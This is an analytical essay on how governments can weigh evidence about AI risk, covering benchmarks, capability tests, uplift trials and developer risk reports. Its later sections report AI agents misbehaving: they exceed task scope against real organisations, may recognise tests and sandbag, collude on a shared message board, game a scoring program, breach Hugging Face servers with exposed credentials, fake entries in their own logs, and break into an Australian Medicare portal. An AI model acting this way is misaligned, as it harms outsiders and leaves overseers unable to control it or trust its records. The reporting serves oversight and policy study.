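In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argue that too high a standard of evidence can stop a government from getting the evidence it is waiting for. They object to postponing rules on transparency and accountability until someone proves they are needed, not to using evidence in general.

Their historical examples are tobacco and fossil fuels. They quote a cancer doctor who told the US Congress in 1965 not to act on smoking without "reasonably positive evidence", and the physicist Fred Singer, who wrote in 1990 that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic action. They put these next to a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which quotation is about AI. They also point out that five of the seventeen researchers behind the 2024 article had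 ties to companies that AI regulation might affect, and that the article did not disclose those ties.

The tobacco comparison shows that industries can use calls for more research to delay regulation, but not that a particular call is insincere or mistaken. The US Surgeon General concluded in 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer, so by 1965 the industry's defenders were disputing a large body of evidence. No comparable body of evidence shows that AI will cause a catastrophe. Undisclosed interests are a reason to check the researchers' factual claims more carefully, but the strength of their argument depends on its premises.

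A stronger objection is that some risks give little warning. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and Casper and colleagues think this record helped people discount safety warnings. Nine successes alone rule out, with 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 28% per flight. A model's first year without a disaster may be similarly weak evidence against rare failures, even with millions of users, because the dangerous conditions may not have arisen yet.

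The available evidence is also a biased sample. Researchers have made more progress on detecting openly racist statements by chatbots than on detecting whether chatbots subtly associate certain groups with worse jobs, because open racism is easier to test for. Companies also choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on the causes, so other developers lost the chance to learn from the failure.

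Casper and colleagues therefore separate substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which limits how they do it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is procedural. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments, incident reports and similar requirements would produce the missing evidence.

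Companies may not produce that evidence voluntarily, because a written record of a danger can be used against them in court. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw may help an opposing lawyer. If every developer must document its risks, a company can no longer protect itself by staying silent, and courts can compare one company's precautions with another's.

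They list fifteen such objectives. As of February 2025, they judged that the EU fully met nine, and that Britain and the United States each fully met one, which was to have a government institute for AI. California has since imposed some of the others through SB 53. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises where AI researchers from many countries agree, supports reporting by frontier developers for the same reason, because it would help researchers understand the risks.

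### Where the two sides still disagree

The two camps agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Bommasani and colleagues had already supported transparency requirements and suggested a registry of capable models, and Narayanan and Kapoor borrow the phrase "evidence-seeking policies". Many of the seventeen returned to the subject a year later in the Science article *Advancing Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2025).

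Researchers still disagree about how soon to require disclosure. Bommasani and colleagues wanted more study of which companies a transparency law should cover and how much they should report. Casper and colleagues call the harm from setting the threshold for coverage in the wrong place "practically negligible", since some companies would merely do extra paperwork. They argue that leading developers have already promised to do much of this work, but they don't measure the burden on smaller ones. Mandatory reports can also become a formality, and a developer can report only on dangers it has looked for. These are good reasons to design the rules carefully and review them, but weaker reasons to have no rules, because mistakes would be fairly easy to correct.

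Another objection is that reporting requirements could lead to stricter regulation. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded lawmakers, which is what evidence-based policy is supposed to allow.

The sides remain further apart on substantive restrictions. A January 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, criticises the evidence dilemma. Its author objects that the 2025 edition of Bengio's report used phrases such as "impending risk" while admitting that the evidence was limited, and argues that drastic action against an extraordinary danger requires extraordinary evidence. A commenter answered that keeping the status quo is also a decision, and that a government without good evidence can't make its decision evidence-based by doing nothing. The author replied that money spent on AI risk could go to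 causes with proven benefits. That is a fair point about spending, but funding other causes doesn't settle whether a government should let a company release a model. The author does support general preparation for crises, citing Finland's policy of securing its critical supplies. This is close to what Narayanan and Kapoor call resilience.

### The precautionary principle

Environmental law offers a rule for acting under uncertainty, called the precautionary principle. In its weak form, which governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration, a lack of full scientific certainty is not a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against threats of serious or irreversible damage. A stronger form, which a group of scientists and activists endorsed at Wingspread, Wisconsin, in 1998, puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the risky activity. Applied to frontier AI, this form would require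 a developer to show that a model is safe before releasing it.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argued in the early 2000s that the weak form of the precautionary principle is sensible but says little, since hardly anyone demands full certainty, and that the strong form is paralysing, because restrictions create risks too. If a government holds back a model that is good at finding security flaws, attackers can't use it, but hospitals can't use it to repair their systems either. A rule against any action that might cause serious harm would forbid both releasing the model and holding it back. According to Sunstein, people think the strong form gives clear advice because they notice some of the risks and overlook others. He accepted a narrower version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, provided that governments also count the costs and dangers of the precautions.

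The philosopher Daniel Steel defended the precautionary principle in 2014 by adding a requirement of proportionality. A government first decides how serious a harm must be, and how strong the evidence for it, to justify a precaution. It must then apply the same test to each precaution and reject any that would itself create such a harm. Of those that pass, it should prefer the less costly. On this account, the principle can recommend a course of action even when every option carries some risk.

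Steel's version gives a useful check on arguments about AI. Someone who wants to halt development because of a plausible but unproven catastrophe must take equally seriously one that the halt might cause, for example by leaving a reckless rival in the lead. Someone who opposes the halt by citing that rival can't dismiss the original danger as speculative. Officials still have to decide for themselves what counts as plausible.

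Some developers already take precautions without proof that a model is dangerous. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices trying to make biological weapons. The companies treated this uncertainty as sufficient reason to add safeguards, which still let them release the models. Withholding the models altogether would need a separate argument.

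### A worked example with invented numbers

An example with invented numbers makes the dispute easier to follow. The unit could be a billion dollars or any other measure of harm. Suppose that a new kind of model has a 5% chance of being seriously dangerous, and that if it is, the loss will be 1,000. The government can restrict it now at a cost of 30, which would avert 80% of the loss.

The government could instead pay 1 for a study and restrict the model only if the study raises an alarm. The study detects 80% of dangerous models and gives a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. Because it takes time, restricting the model afterwards averts only 50% of the loss. The expected cost of each option, meaning the average over many such decisions, is:

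- Acting now costs 30, plus a 5% chance of the remaining loss of 200. The total is 30 + 10 = 40.
- Never acting costs nothing at first but leaves a 5% chance of losing 1,000, which comes to 50.
- Studying first costs 1. An alarm follows in 13.5% of cases (4% true and 9.5% false), which adds about 4 for the restrictions. A danger that the study detects still causes a loss of 500, and one that it misses causes the full 1,000, which adds 20 + 10 = 30. The total is about 35.

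Studying first is therefore the cheapest option. The value of information is how much a study is expected to improve the outcome of a decision. Here the study improves the expected outcome by about 6 before its own cost, so the government should be willing to pay up to that much for it.

The example also shows that a sensible standard of evidence can fall far short of proof. Most alarms are false, so the chance that the model is dangerous after an alarm is only about 30%. Acting is still right, since it costs 30 and averts an expected loss of about 148. If no study were possible, acting now would be better than never acting at any probability of danger above 3.75%, which is the cost of acting divided by the loss it averts if the model is dangerous (30 / 800).

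That ratio makes Bommasani and colleagues' principle precise. If the restriction cost 300 instead of 30, the probability would have to exceed 37.5%, so a more committal policy needs stronger evidence. The ratio also illustrates Narayanan and Kapoor's worry. If the possible loss were 100,000, a probability of 0.04% would justify the original restriction, and no forecaster can reliably tell 0.04% from 0.004%.

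The result depends heavily on how much of the loss a late response can still avert. If acting after the study averts less than about 38% of the loss, acting now has a lower expected cost than studying first. If the study took no time, so that acting afterwards still averted 80%, the expected cost of studying first would fall to about 23. The delay therefore adds 12 to the expected cost, twelve times the price of the study.

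### When nobody can agree on the probability

Now suppose that experts can't agree on 5%, and their estimates range from 1% to 20%. A government can compare options by their regret, which is how much more an option costs than the best option would at the same probability. A cautious government might choose the option whose largest regret across that range is smallest.

| Option | Expected cost at 1% | Expected cost at 5% | Expected cost at 20% | Largest regret |
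|---|---|---|---|---|
| Act now | 32 | 40 | 70 | 22 |
| Study first | 10.2 | 35 | 128 | 58 |
| Never act | 10 | 50 | 200 | 130 |

By this rule, the government should act now. At worst, it would spend 22 more than it needed to if the right figure was 1%, whereas studying first could leave it 58 worse off than acting at once if the right figure was 20%.

The two rules disagree because they use different parts of the range. Expected cost depends only on the average probability. If a government gives 79% of the weight to the 1% estimate and 21% to the 20% estimate, the average is about 5%, so studying first still has the lowest expected cost, about 35. The regret rule uses only the two ends of the range, regardless of how likely each is, and the wrong choice causes more regret at the high end.

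The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher explained in 1974 why waiting can be worthwhile. They considered a developer who could build on a natural area now or wait to learn more about its value. Building destroys the area for good, while waiting leaves both choices open, so even someone indifferent to risk should count the lost choice against building. Economists call the benefit of keeping such a choice open "option value".

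In the AI example, a government that waits may avoid an unnecessary restriction, which would cost 30. If the chance of danger is 5%, restricting only after an alarm saves about 26 on average. But the government loses 12 through the delay and 8 through dangers that the study misses, and the study costs 1. These total 21, which is less than the saving, so it should wait. If the chance is 20%, waiting saves about 23 but loses 48 through the delay and 32 through missed dangers. The losses are larger because there are more real dangers to reach late or miss, and they exceed the saving, so the government should not wait.

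Arrow and Fisher's argument can therefore support either side. A permanent ban can destroy options, and so can publishing a model's weights. In a 2026 essay, LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, urges governments to make great efforts now to keep their future choices open, an approach it calls "radical optionality". To decide which options to protect, governments still have to judge which losses would be permanent.

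Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, developed a method called robust decision making for cases where people can't agree on the probabilities. Analysts start with a set of policies, test each against many possible futures, and look for the conditions in which it fails. They often use regret to measure failure, but they don't have to let one extreme case determine the choice. They show officials which assumptions change the answer, then try to design a policy that fails less often.

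In the example, two assumptions matter most. The regret rule would also favour studying first if the experts could rule out probabilities above about 11%, or if action after the study averted at least 72% of the loss. Narrowing the range of estimates may be very hard, for the reasons Narayanan and Kapoor give, but a government can improve its later response.

Suppose the government spends another 3 on preparation while the study runs. It drafts the legal powers it would need, requires developers to report incidents, and helps hospitals and utilities repair their software, so that late action averts 75% of the loss instead of 50%. The expected cost of studying first falls to about 28, and its largest regret falls to about 21. Studying first is now better than acting at once under both rules, though only narrowly on regret. If the developer publishes the weights before the study ends, legal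 powers over the company lose most of their effect, and the result depends on how much of the loss the repairs alone can avert.

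## Evidence from tests and experiments before release

The imaginary study in the last example detected 80% of dangerous models and gave a false alarm for 10% of safe ones. Officials almost never have such figures for a real test, because there is no collection of confirmed dangerous models to try it on. They have to look at how the testers ran the test to work out what it would miss. Before a release they may see benchmark scores, capability evaluations, uplift studies, comparisons with existing tools, and a risk report from the developer.

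### Benchmarks

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. Because all models face the same tasks, officials can use scores to compare models, track progress and decide which models need closer study. Scores don't justify much more than that, because they are averages, and a decision often depends on the best or the worst a model can do.

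In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) measured a ceiling and a floor for the performance of 18 models. The ceiling is the chance that at least one of several attempts at a task succeeds, and the floor is the chance that all of them do. The researchers wrote 544 short tasks that most people find easy, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The tasks come in families of four close variants, and each model attempted each task six times.

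Suppose a model answers a task correctly five times out of six, for an ordinary score of 83%. If someone picks four of the six answers at random, at least three will be right, so the ceiling, which is the chance that at least one is right, is 100%. The floor, which is the chance that all four are right, is 33%, because only five of the 15 possible picks avoid the wrong answer. In general, with *c* right answers out of *n*, the floor for *k* attempts is C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* things from *n*. If all four tasks in a family have these results, the chance that all 16 attempts succeed is about 1%.

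The five best models scored 96% to 98% on a single attempt. Their ceiling was 100% for every family, but their floor, the chance of getting all 16 attempts right, averaged 86%. Across the 18 models, the gap between ceiling and floor ranged from 8 to 80 percentage points. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text.

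These figures probably exaggerate how often models fail at ordinary work, because Kelly and colleagues kept only tasks that at least one earlier model had got wrong. On the original task in each family, individual human testers were right 91% of the time, below the best models' single-attempt scores. Each person answered a task only once, so there is no human floor to compare with the models'.

Whether a system's best or worst performance matters more depends on the decision. Officials who worry about misuse should look at the best performance, because an attacker can keep trying in private and needs only one success. A hospital that wants to automate prescriptions needs a system whose worst performance is still good, and so does a developer that relies on a filter to stop dangerous requests. If the filter stops 99% of them, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts still has a 63% chance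 of getting at least one through.

The best-known summary of benchmark results is METR's time horizon, the length of task at which a model succeeds half the time, measured by how long skilled people take to do it. In January, METR (2026) published a warning from one of the measure's main authors that many people overstate its precision, and that it does not show how long a model can work independently. A 50% success rate also leaves a wide gap between how often a model succeeds at least once in several attempts and how often it succeeds in all of them. If attempts were independent, the model would succeed at least once in four attempts 94% of the time, and in all four only 6% of the time.

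Scores can also be too high because a model saw the answers during training. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that about 34% of the tasks in one suite METR uses have public solutions, though it is unclear how many of those tasks count towards the time horizon. Kelly and colleagues kept about 80% of their tasks private to reduce this problem.

### Capability evaluations

In a capability evaluation, testers choose a harmful outcome, such as a break-in at a power company, and build tasks that need the same skills. They want to know whether the model can do these tasks at all, so they give it tools, let it try repeatedly, and often remove its safeguards to see what someone who got round them could do. A success can justify stronger safeguards or a delay for further study, but a failure is harder to interpret because better testers might have got the model to succeed.

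Elicitation is the work of drawing out a model's best performance. A model may fail a test because its instructions were vague, it lacked a tool, or the testers stopped too soon, and finding out which takes time. Before Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it. METR ran a few of its own evaluations and relied mainly on past trends and on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Testers can probably spot a large jump in ability that way, but they could easily miss a skill that takes weeks of careful prompting to bring out.

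A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. Newer models showed far less of this behaviour in later tests. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, but AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised the test. The improvement should carry over to ordinary use if it came from better training, but it may not if the models were cautious only because they thought they were being tested.

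METR (2026) raised the same concern in March, when it reviewed Anthropic's report on whether Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. It mainly worried that Anthropic's assessment of the model's behaviour could be less reliable if the model was able to recognise tests.

*AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026) reports that AISI issued technical guidance in October on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate frontier models. AISI also studies sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. In a 2025 exercise, AISI and its collaborators trained some models to hide skills. A second team tried to identify these models but couldn't reliably tell them from ordinary ones. Further training on a single correct answer brought back the hidden skills, but it sometimes improved the ordinary models too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding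 skills.

The July tests exposed a more basic gap in how testers contain a model. AISI had deliberately left Mythos 5 connected to the internet, which was its standard practice for cyber tests, and has since stopped doing so. Tests without a connection are safer for outsiders but less like a real attack, so AISI may now learn less about what a model could do with internet access.

Those runs also lacked the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its public models, so they are good evidence of what the model will do without them but overstate the danger from the version most people can use. Capability evaluations can also overstate danger because a model that succeeds at a tidy test task may be of little help with the messy real one. Researchers can check this by watching people try to use the model for real work.

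### Uplift studies

In an uplift study, researchers randomly assign people to do a task with or without AI help, so any large difference in success between the two groups is probably due to the AI. The result can help an official decide whether a danger justifies filters that also hinder legitimate users. Most such studies have been too small to detect anything but a very large effect.

The trial by Hong and colleagues is the largest public trial of this kind in a biology laboratory. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 novices worked alone on tasks that together model how to build a virus from its genetic sequence. They all had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols or teachers. For help, 77 of them could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety filters off, and the other 76 could use only the internet. The staff who judged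 the results didn't know which group a sample came from.

The main outcome was whether participants completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI help cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or raising it from 6.6% to about 17%.

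Other results suggested a modest benefit. In the AI group, 68.8% of people succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance. It was significant among participants who attended nearly every session. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. After the trial, they pooled all five tasks, including two outside the core sequence, and estimated that AI help multiplies the success rate on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval, the range that holds 95% of the probability under their statistical model, runs from 0.74 to 2.62.

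The trial was large enough to detect the result its designers expected, with 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group completing the core tasks. But so few people finished that it had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A trial like this would therefore miss a real doubling 64% of the time, and would give a non-significant result about 95% of the time if AI help made no difference. An official who began by thinking these two possibilities equally likely should now favour "no difference" by only about 60 to 40.

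### Applying a 2025 result to late-2026 models

The trial also tested models much older than one released in late 2026, which makes its result harder for a regulator to apply to such a model. Participants mostly used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and GPT-5 became available only in the trial's last weeks. How far the result applies to newer models depends on why participants failed.

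Some failures came from the models, which often recommended the wrong sequences and materials when participants assembled DNA. Later models may well make fewer of these mistakes, and Hong and colleagues point to a specialised biology system that had already reduced them. Other failures seem to have come from a lack of practical skill. Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, probably because a video can show a technique that is hard to describe. Improved written answers won't necessarily help much with such techniques.

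The participants may also have used the models badly. Two-fifths of the AI group never uploaded a picture to the model. However, people who used the models more did no better at growing cells, which is evidence against this explanation. Users' skills and the tools around the models will change, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst-case risk from frontier models.

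The null result therefore gives weak reassurance about mid-2025 models and almost none about their successors. A more durable finding is that high scores on written biology tests did not turn into large gains for novices in the laboratory. If a new model has excellent benchmark scores, a regulator should ask for a laboratory trial before assuming that the model makes novices dangerous.

Newer trials already exist. In an October reply reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Dario Amodei gave "concerning results in bio uplift trials" as a reason for Anthropic's strong biological safeguards. To weigh those results against the 2025 trial, officials would need the same details that Hong and colleagues published, including how many people took part and what they had to do.

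A regulator who wanted a firm answer about a new model would need a much larger trial. If about 6.6% of unaided novices finish, by a standard calculation the trial would need more than 400 people per group to have a 90% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Eight weeks of laboratory time for over 800 people would be very expensive. Measuring progress through individual steps, as Hong and colleagues also did, requires fewer people, but nobody knows how much an extra step or two adds to the chance of completing a real weapon.

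### Marginal risk

Every uplift study and every estimate of marginal risk needs a baseline to compare AI help with. Researchers choose a specific harm, find out what people can already do without the model, and test how much the model adds. They should also consider how well existing defences would protect against that harm. A 2024 framework by Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues for models with public weights includes all of these steps, as well as stating assumptions.

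Officials can use marginal risk to judge whether restricting one model would achieve much, which was the point in dispute when the Commerce Department restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. The estimate depends heavily on the baseline. Hong and colleagues compared AI help with the internet alone. A developer preparing a release in late 2026 might prefer to compare its model with those already on the market, which will usually make the added risk look smaller. Both comparisons are legitimate, but the first is about the danger from AI as a whole and the second is about the effect of one more release.

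Comparing a new model only with existing models can let risk build up unnoticed. Suppose a regulator allows any release that raises novices' success rate by less than 5 percentage points over the previous model, and five models in a row each raise it by 3 points. All five pass, but together they raise the success rate by 15 points. Developers can also each cite the others' models, so that no single model seems to add much even though together they add a great deal. A regulator can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI. Under Anthropic's safety policy, its risk reports cover cases where a model poses a serious risk but adds little to what rivals already offer.

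### Risk reports and safety cases

In a risk report, a developer explains how dangerous it thinks its models are and why. The developer often argues this through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It lists ways a catastrophe could happen, breaks the claim that each is unlikely into smaller claims, and gives evidence for each smaller claim. Officials can use the report to judge whether the developer's reasons justify a release and to decide what else to ask for.

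*Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) was an early attempt to assess the risk from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developer did not intend. The report concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of such models contributing to a catastrophe.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows the structure of such an argument. One of its main claims is that Anthropic's models are very unlikely to have severe misalignment that pervades their behaviour and that Anthropic has failed to notice. Anthropic supports this with its experience of earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce bad behaviour, an analysis of how it trained the current models, and direct tests of their behaviour. It rates the problem as "unlikely" on two of these grounds and only "somewhat unlikely" on the other two.

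Several moderate reasons to think a model is safe can add up to a strong one, but only if they don't share a weakness. Two checks that each miss 20% of dangerous models for unrelated reasons will together miss only 4%, but they will still miss 20% if both fail on the same models. Test recognition could be a shared weakness, because it could distort the tests of current models and make earlier ones look safer than they were. Anthropic lists among the report's limitations the possibility that models recognise tests more often than it believes.

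In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe from misalignment low as of July 2026. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and training.

Jurkovic and colleagues could not confirm that the models were well aligned. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there was one. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They worked only from the internal version of the report, so they checked its argument but did not test the models.

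A regulator should care as much about why METR agreed as about the agreement itself. If a model is safe because its developer trained it well, a more capable successor might be safe too. But if it is safe mainly because it isn't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, the reassurance weakens with each new model.

In its previous report, from February, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development (R&D). It relied partly on a survey about how people used the model. In May, METR (2026) objected that the sample was small and the questions too coarse, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR said it would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but it accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports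 that the model had automated any key field.

According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the August report again rated this risk low, but with less confidence, because the models had become too good for Anthropic's best task-based tests to measure. The post also notes that Anthropic had discovered an eleven-month gap in one of its filters against chemical and biological misuse. Because such gaps can occur, a safety case that relies on a filter also needs evidence that the filter is running.

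In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models had been low. But METR also thought it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research, which officials would have missed if they saw only the word "low".

### No evidence of danger at the release of Mythos 5

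A test that finds nothing alarming is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would probably have produced a different result. In the earlier example, the chance that a model was dangerous began at 5%. If a study that detects 80% of dangerous models raises no alarm, that chance falls to about 1%. If the study detects only 10% of them, the chance falls to just 4.5%, even if the study never gives false alarms. An official could truthfully report "no evidence of danger" in both cases, though only the first result makes danger much less likely.

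METR (2026) ran Mythos 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, on 38 of its hardest software tasks, partly to find out whether the model could automate research. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model in METR's earlier evaluations had solved. METR did not have enough hard tasks to put an upper limit on the model's abilities, so it could not rule out from the scores alone that the model was far more capable than anyone had seen.

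METR had some evidence against that danger. The model sometimes misread detailed instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success. The results also fitted the existing trend, and Anthropic supplied some information that supported the same conclusion. METR concluded that Mythos 5 could probably not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. This is a reasonable judgement about one danger, but it rests on a few observed failures and the assumption that progress was continuing as before.

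METR's findings on automated research have little bearing on other dangers. Three days after METR published them, the Commerce Department restricted the model over a claimed method of bypassing its safeguards. The next month, AISI's tests showed that the model would act against outsiders while trying to complete a task. A model can be poor at running a long research project and still act against outsiders or have safeguards that can be bypassed. METR's findings gave officials some reason not to delay the release over automated research, but no reason to relax the precautions against cyberattack.

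An official who receives any of this evidence can use the table below to check what it supports.

| Evidence | Procedure | Question | Decision it can support | Usual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | Run many models on the same tasks | How do models compare? | Which models to study further | Taking an average for the best or worst a model can do |
| Capability evaluation | Give one model tools and hard, dangerous tasks | Can it do this at all? | Whether to require safeguards or more testing | Taking weak elicitation for lack of ability |
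| Uplift study | Assign people at random to work with or without AI | Does it help people do harm? | Whether a danger justifies limits on users | Taking a small or old null result for safety |
| Marginal-risk comparison | Compare a model with existing tools | What does this release add? | Whether restricting this model would help | Moving the baseline with each release |
| Risk report or safety case | Divide a safety claim into parts and give evidence for each | Why does the developer think the risk is acceptable? | Whether to accept those reasons or ask for more | Counting checks with a shared weakness as independent |

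## Evidence from incidents and use after release

Tests before release mostly reveal the failures that testers think to look for. Others appear once customers use a model, or while its developer runs thousands of copies internally. Officials then have to judge what the records of those failures prove, and the records come in several forms:

- An incident is an event in which an AI system does harm. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, applies this test in its public monitor of AI events. The OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) is an entry for an incident, because users had already lost data.
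- A near miss could have caused harm but didn't, through luck or because a safeguard worked. The OECD has a wider category, "hazard", for any credible risk that has not yet caused harm. One example is the OECD's *OpenAI and Apollo Research Warn of Deceptive Behaviors in Advanced AI Models* (2025).
- An adverse-event report is a statement that harm followed the use of a product. The term comes from medicine, where doctors and patients can file such reports without showing that the drug caused the harm.
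- Usage data are counts of ordinary activity, such as how many tasks people gave a model and how many of them a monitoring system flagged. They give officials a total to compare the failures with.

A single incident proves that a failure can happen under the conditions in which it happened, and that may be enough to act on. A laboratory whose agents have escaped once has a reason to strengthen its containment, whatever the rate of escapes. But one incident doesn't show how often the failure happens. One failure in 100 independent runs is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 0.03% to 5.4%, while one in a billion would suggest a rate close to zero.

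### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was using the ExploitGym benchmark to test models with reduced safeguards. In each task, an agent (a model working on its own with software tools) must break into a program through one specified flaw and prove it has succeeded by retrieving a hidden piece of data called a flag. Many of the tasks had no solution. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), there were 898 tasks, including 198 that none of its models had ever solved.

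OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they shared an internal service for installing software. On 8 July, an agent with an impossible task used this service to post a request for help where other agents could read it. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board over the next five days and posted more than 70,000 messages and files, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

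Within hours, the agents had worked out how to generate the flags without solving the tasks. But they expected the scoring program to also check how they had got the flags, so they looked for ways to fool it. On 10 July, one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day, agents broke into the company's servers to learn how the scoring worked, and about 700 eventually took part. They ran code on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The attack gained them nothing because OpenAI's scoring program had never made the check they were trying to evade.

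Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and announced the intrusion on 16 July. The agents had meanwhile gained administrator access to a research cluster on OpenAI's own network. An OpenAI security alert led to an investigation on 19 July, and OpenAI disclosed its role on 21 July. The known damage was limited, and Scientific American reported that Hugging Face had found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

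OpenAI missed several chances to prevent the breach. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, but the staff on call decided not to stop the evaluation. Heavy agent activity then crashed the software service in early July. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which wiped the first message board, and resumed testing. The agents soon set up another board. OpenAI says the people who handled the crash did not know what the internal team had seen in May.

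### METR's investigation and the UN brief

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI and published their findings on 26 August. About 95% of the attacking agents were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI did not plan to release, and most of the rest were copies of the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol. Of 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined it. Their written reasoning shows that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they tended to help other agents.

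Some agents had also learned to fake entries in the record of their own actions. METR found faked entries in about 7% of the transcripts, all of them obvious small tests. The agents faked entries to deceive the scoring program rather than people, but the technique could also mislead an investigator. Future investigators will need records that the agents cannot alter.

The investigation had other limits. The three researchers couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, even though copies of it had taken part in the attack. They caught it making errors and couldn't rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI set the scope, which left out how the behaviour arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. A regulator deciding whether to restrict the next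 model would want to know all three. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation could take weeks or months.

On 21 September, the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on the breach, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026). It defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. Researchers had long warned that this could happen if a system had a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allowed it to do so. The panel found that all three conditions were present in July, and that stopping this incident is no assurance that people can reliably control AI agents.

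The panel's more obvious lesson was that OpenAI had overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is consistent with the missed alerts. Its more serious lesson was that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do. METR did not examine training, but OpenAI found supporting evidence when it reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model. Agents in that run probed their surroundings and contacted each other without permission more often as training went on, and they sometimes earned rewards for cheating. This evidence comes from one company's training, and other developers' methods may have different effects.

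The brief neither predicts a severe loss of control nor treats the uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. This is a fair reading of a single incident, which makes a worse one more plausible but doesn't show how likely it is.

### How Australia learned of the Medicare breach

On 19 June, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, another internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. It broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public files. Documents released to the Australian parliament show how slowly the news travelled, as Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) recounts:

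- By 12 August, 54 days after the breach, OpenAI's security team had recorded it during a review of past agent activity.
- On 10 September, 29 days later, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, keeps for security tips from the public. Staff first saw the message almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- On 15 September, the agency confirmed that the portal had a security flaw.
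- Nine days after the email, the news reached the prime minister's office and Australia's own AI Safety Institute.

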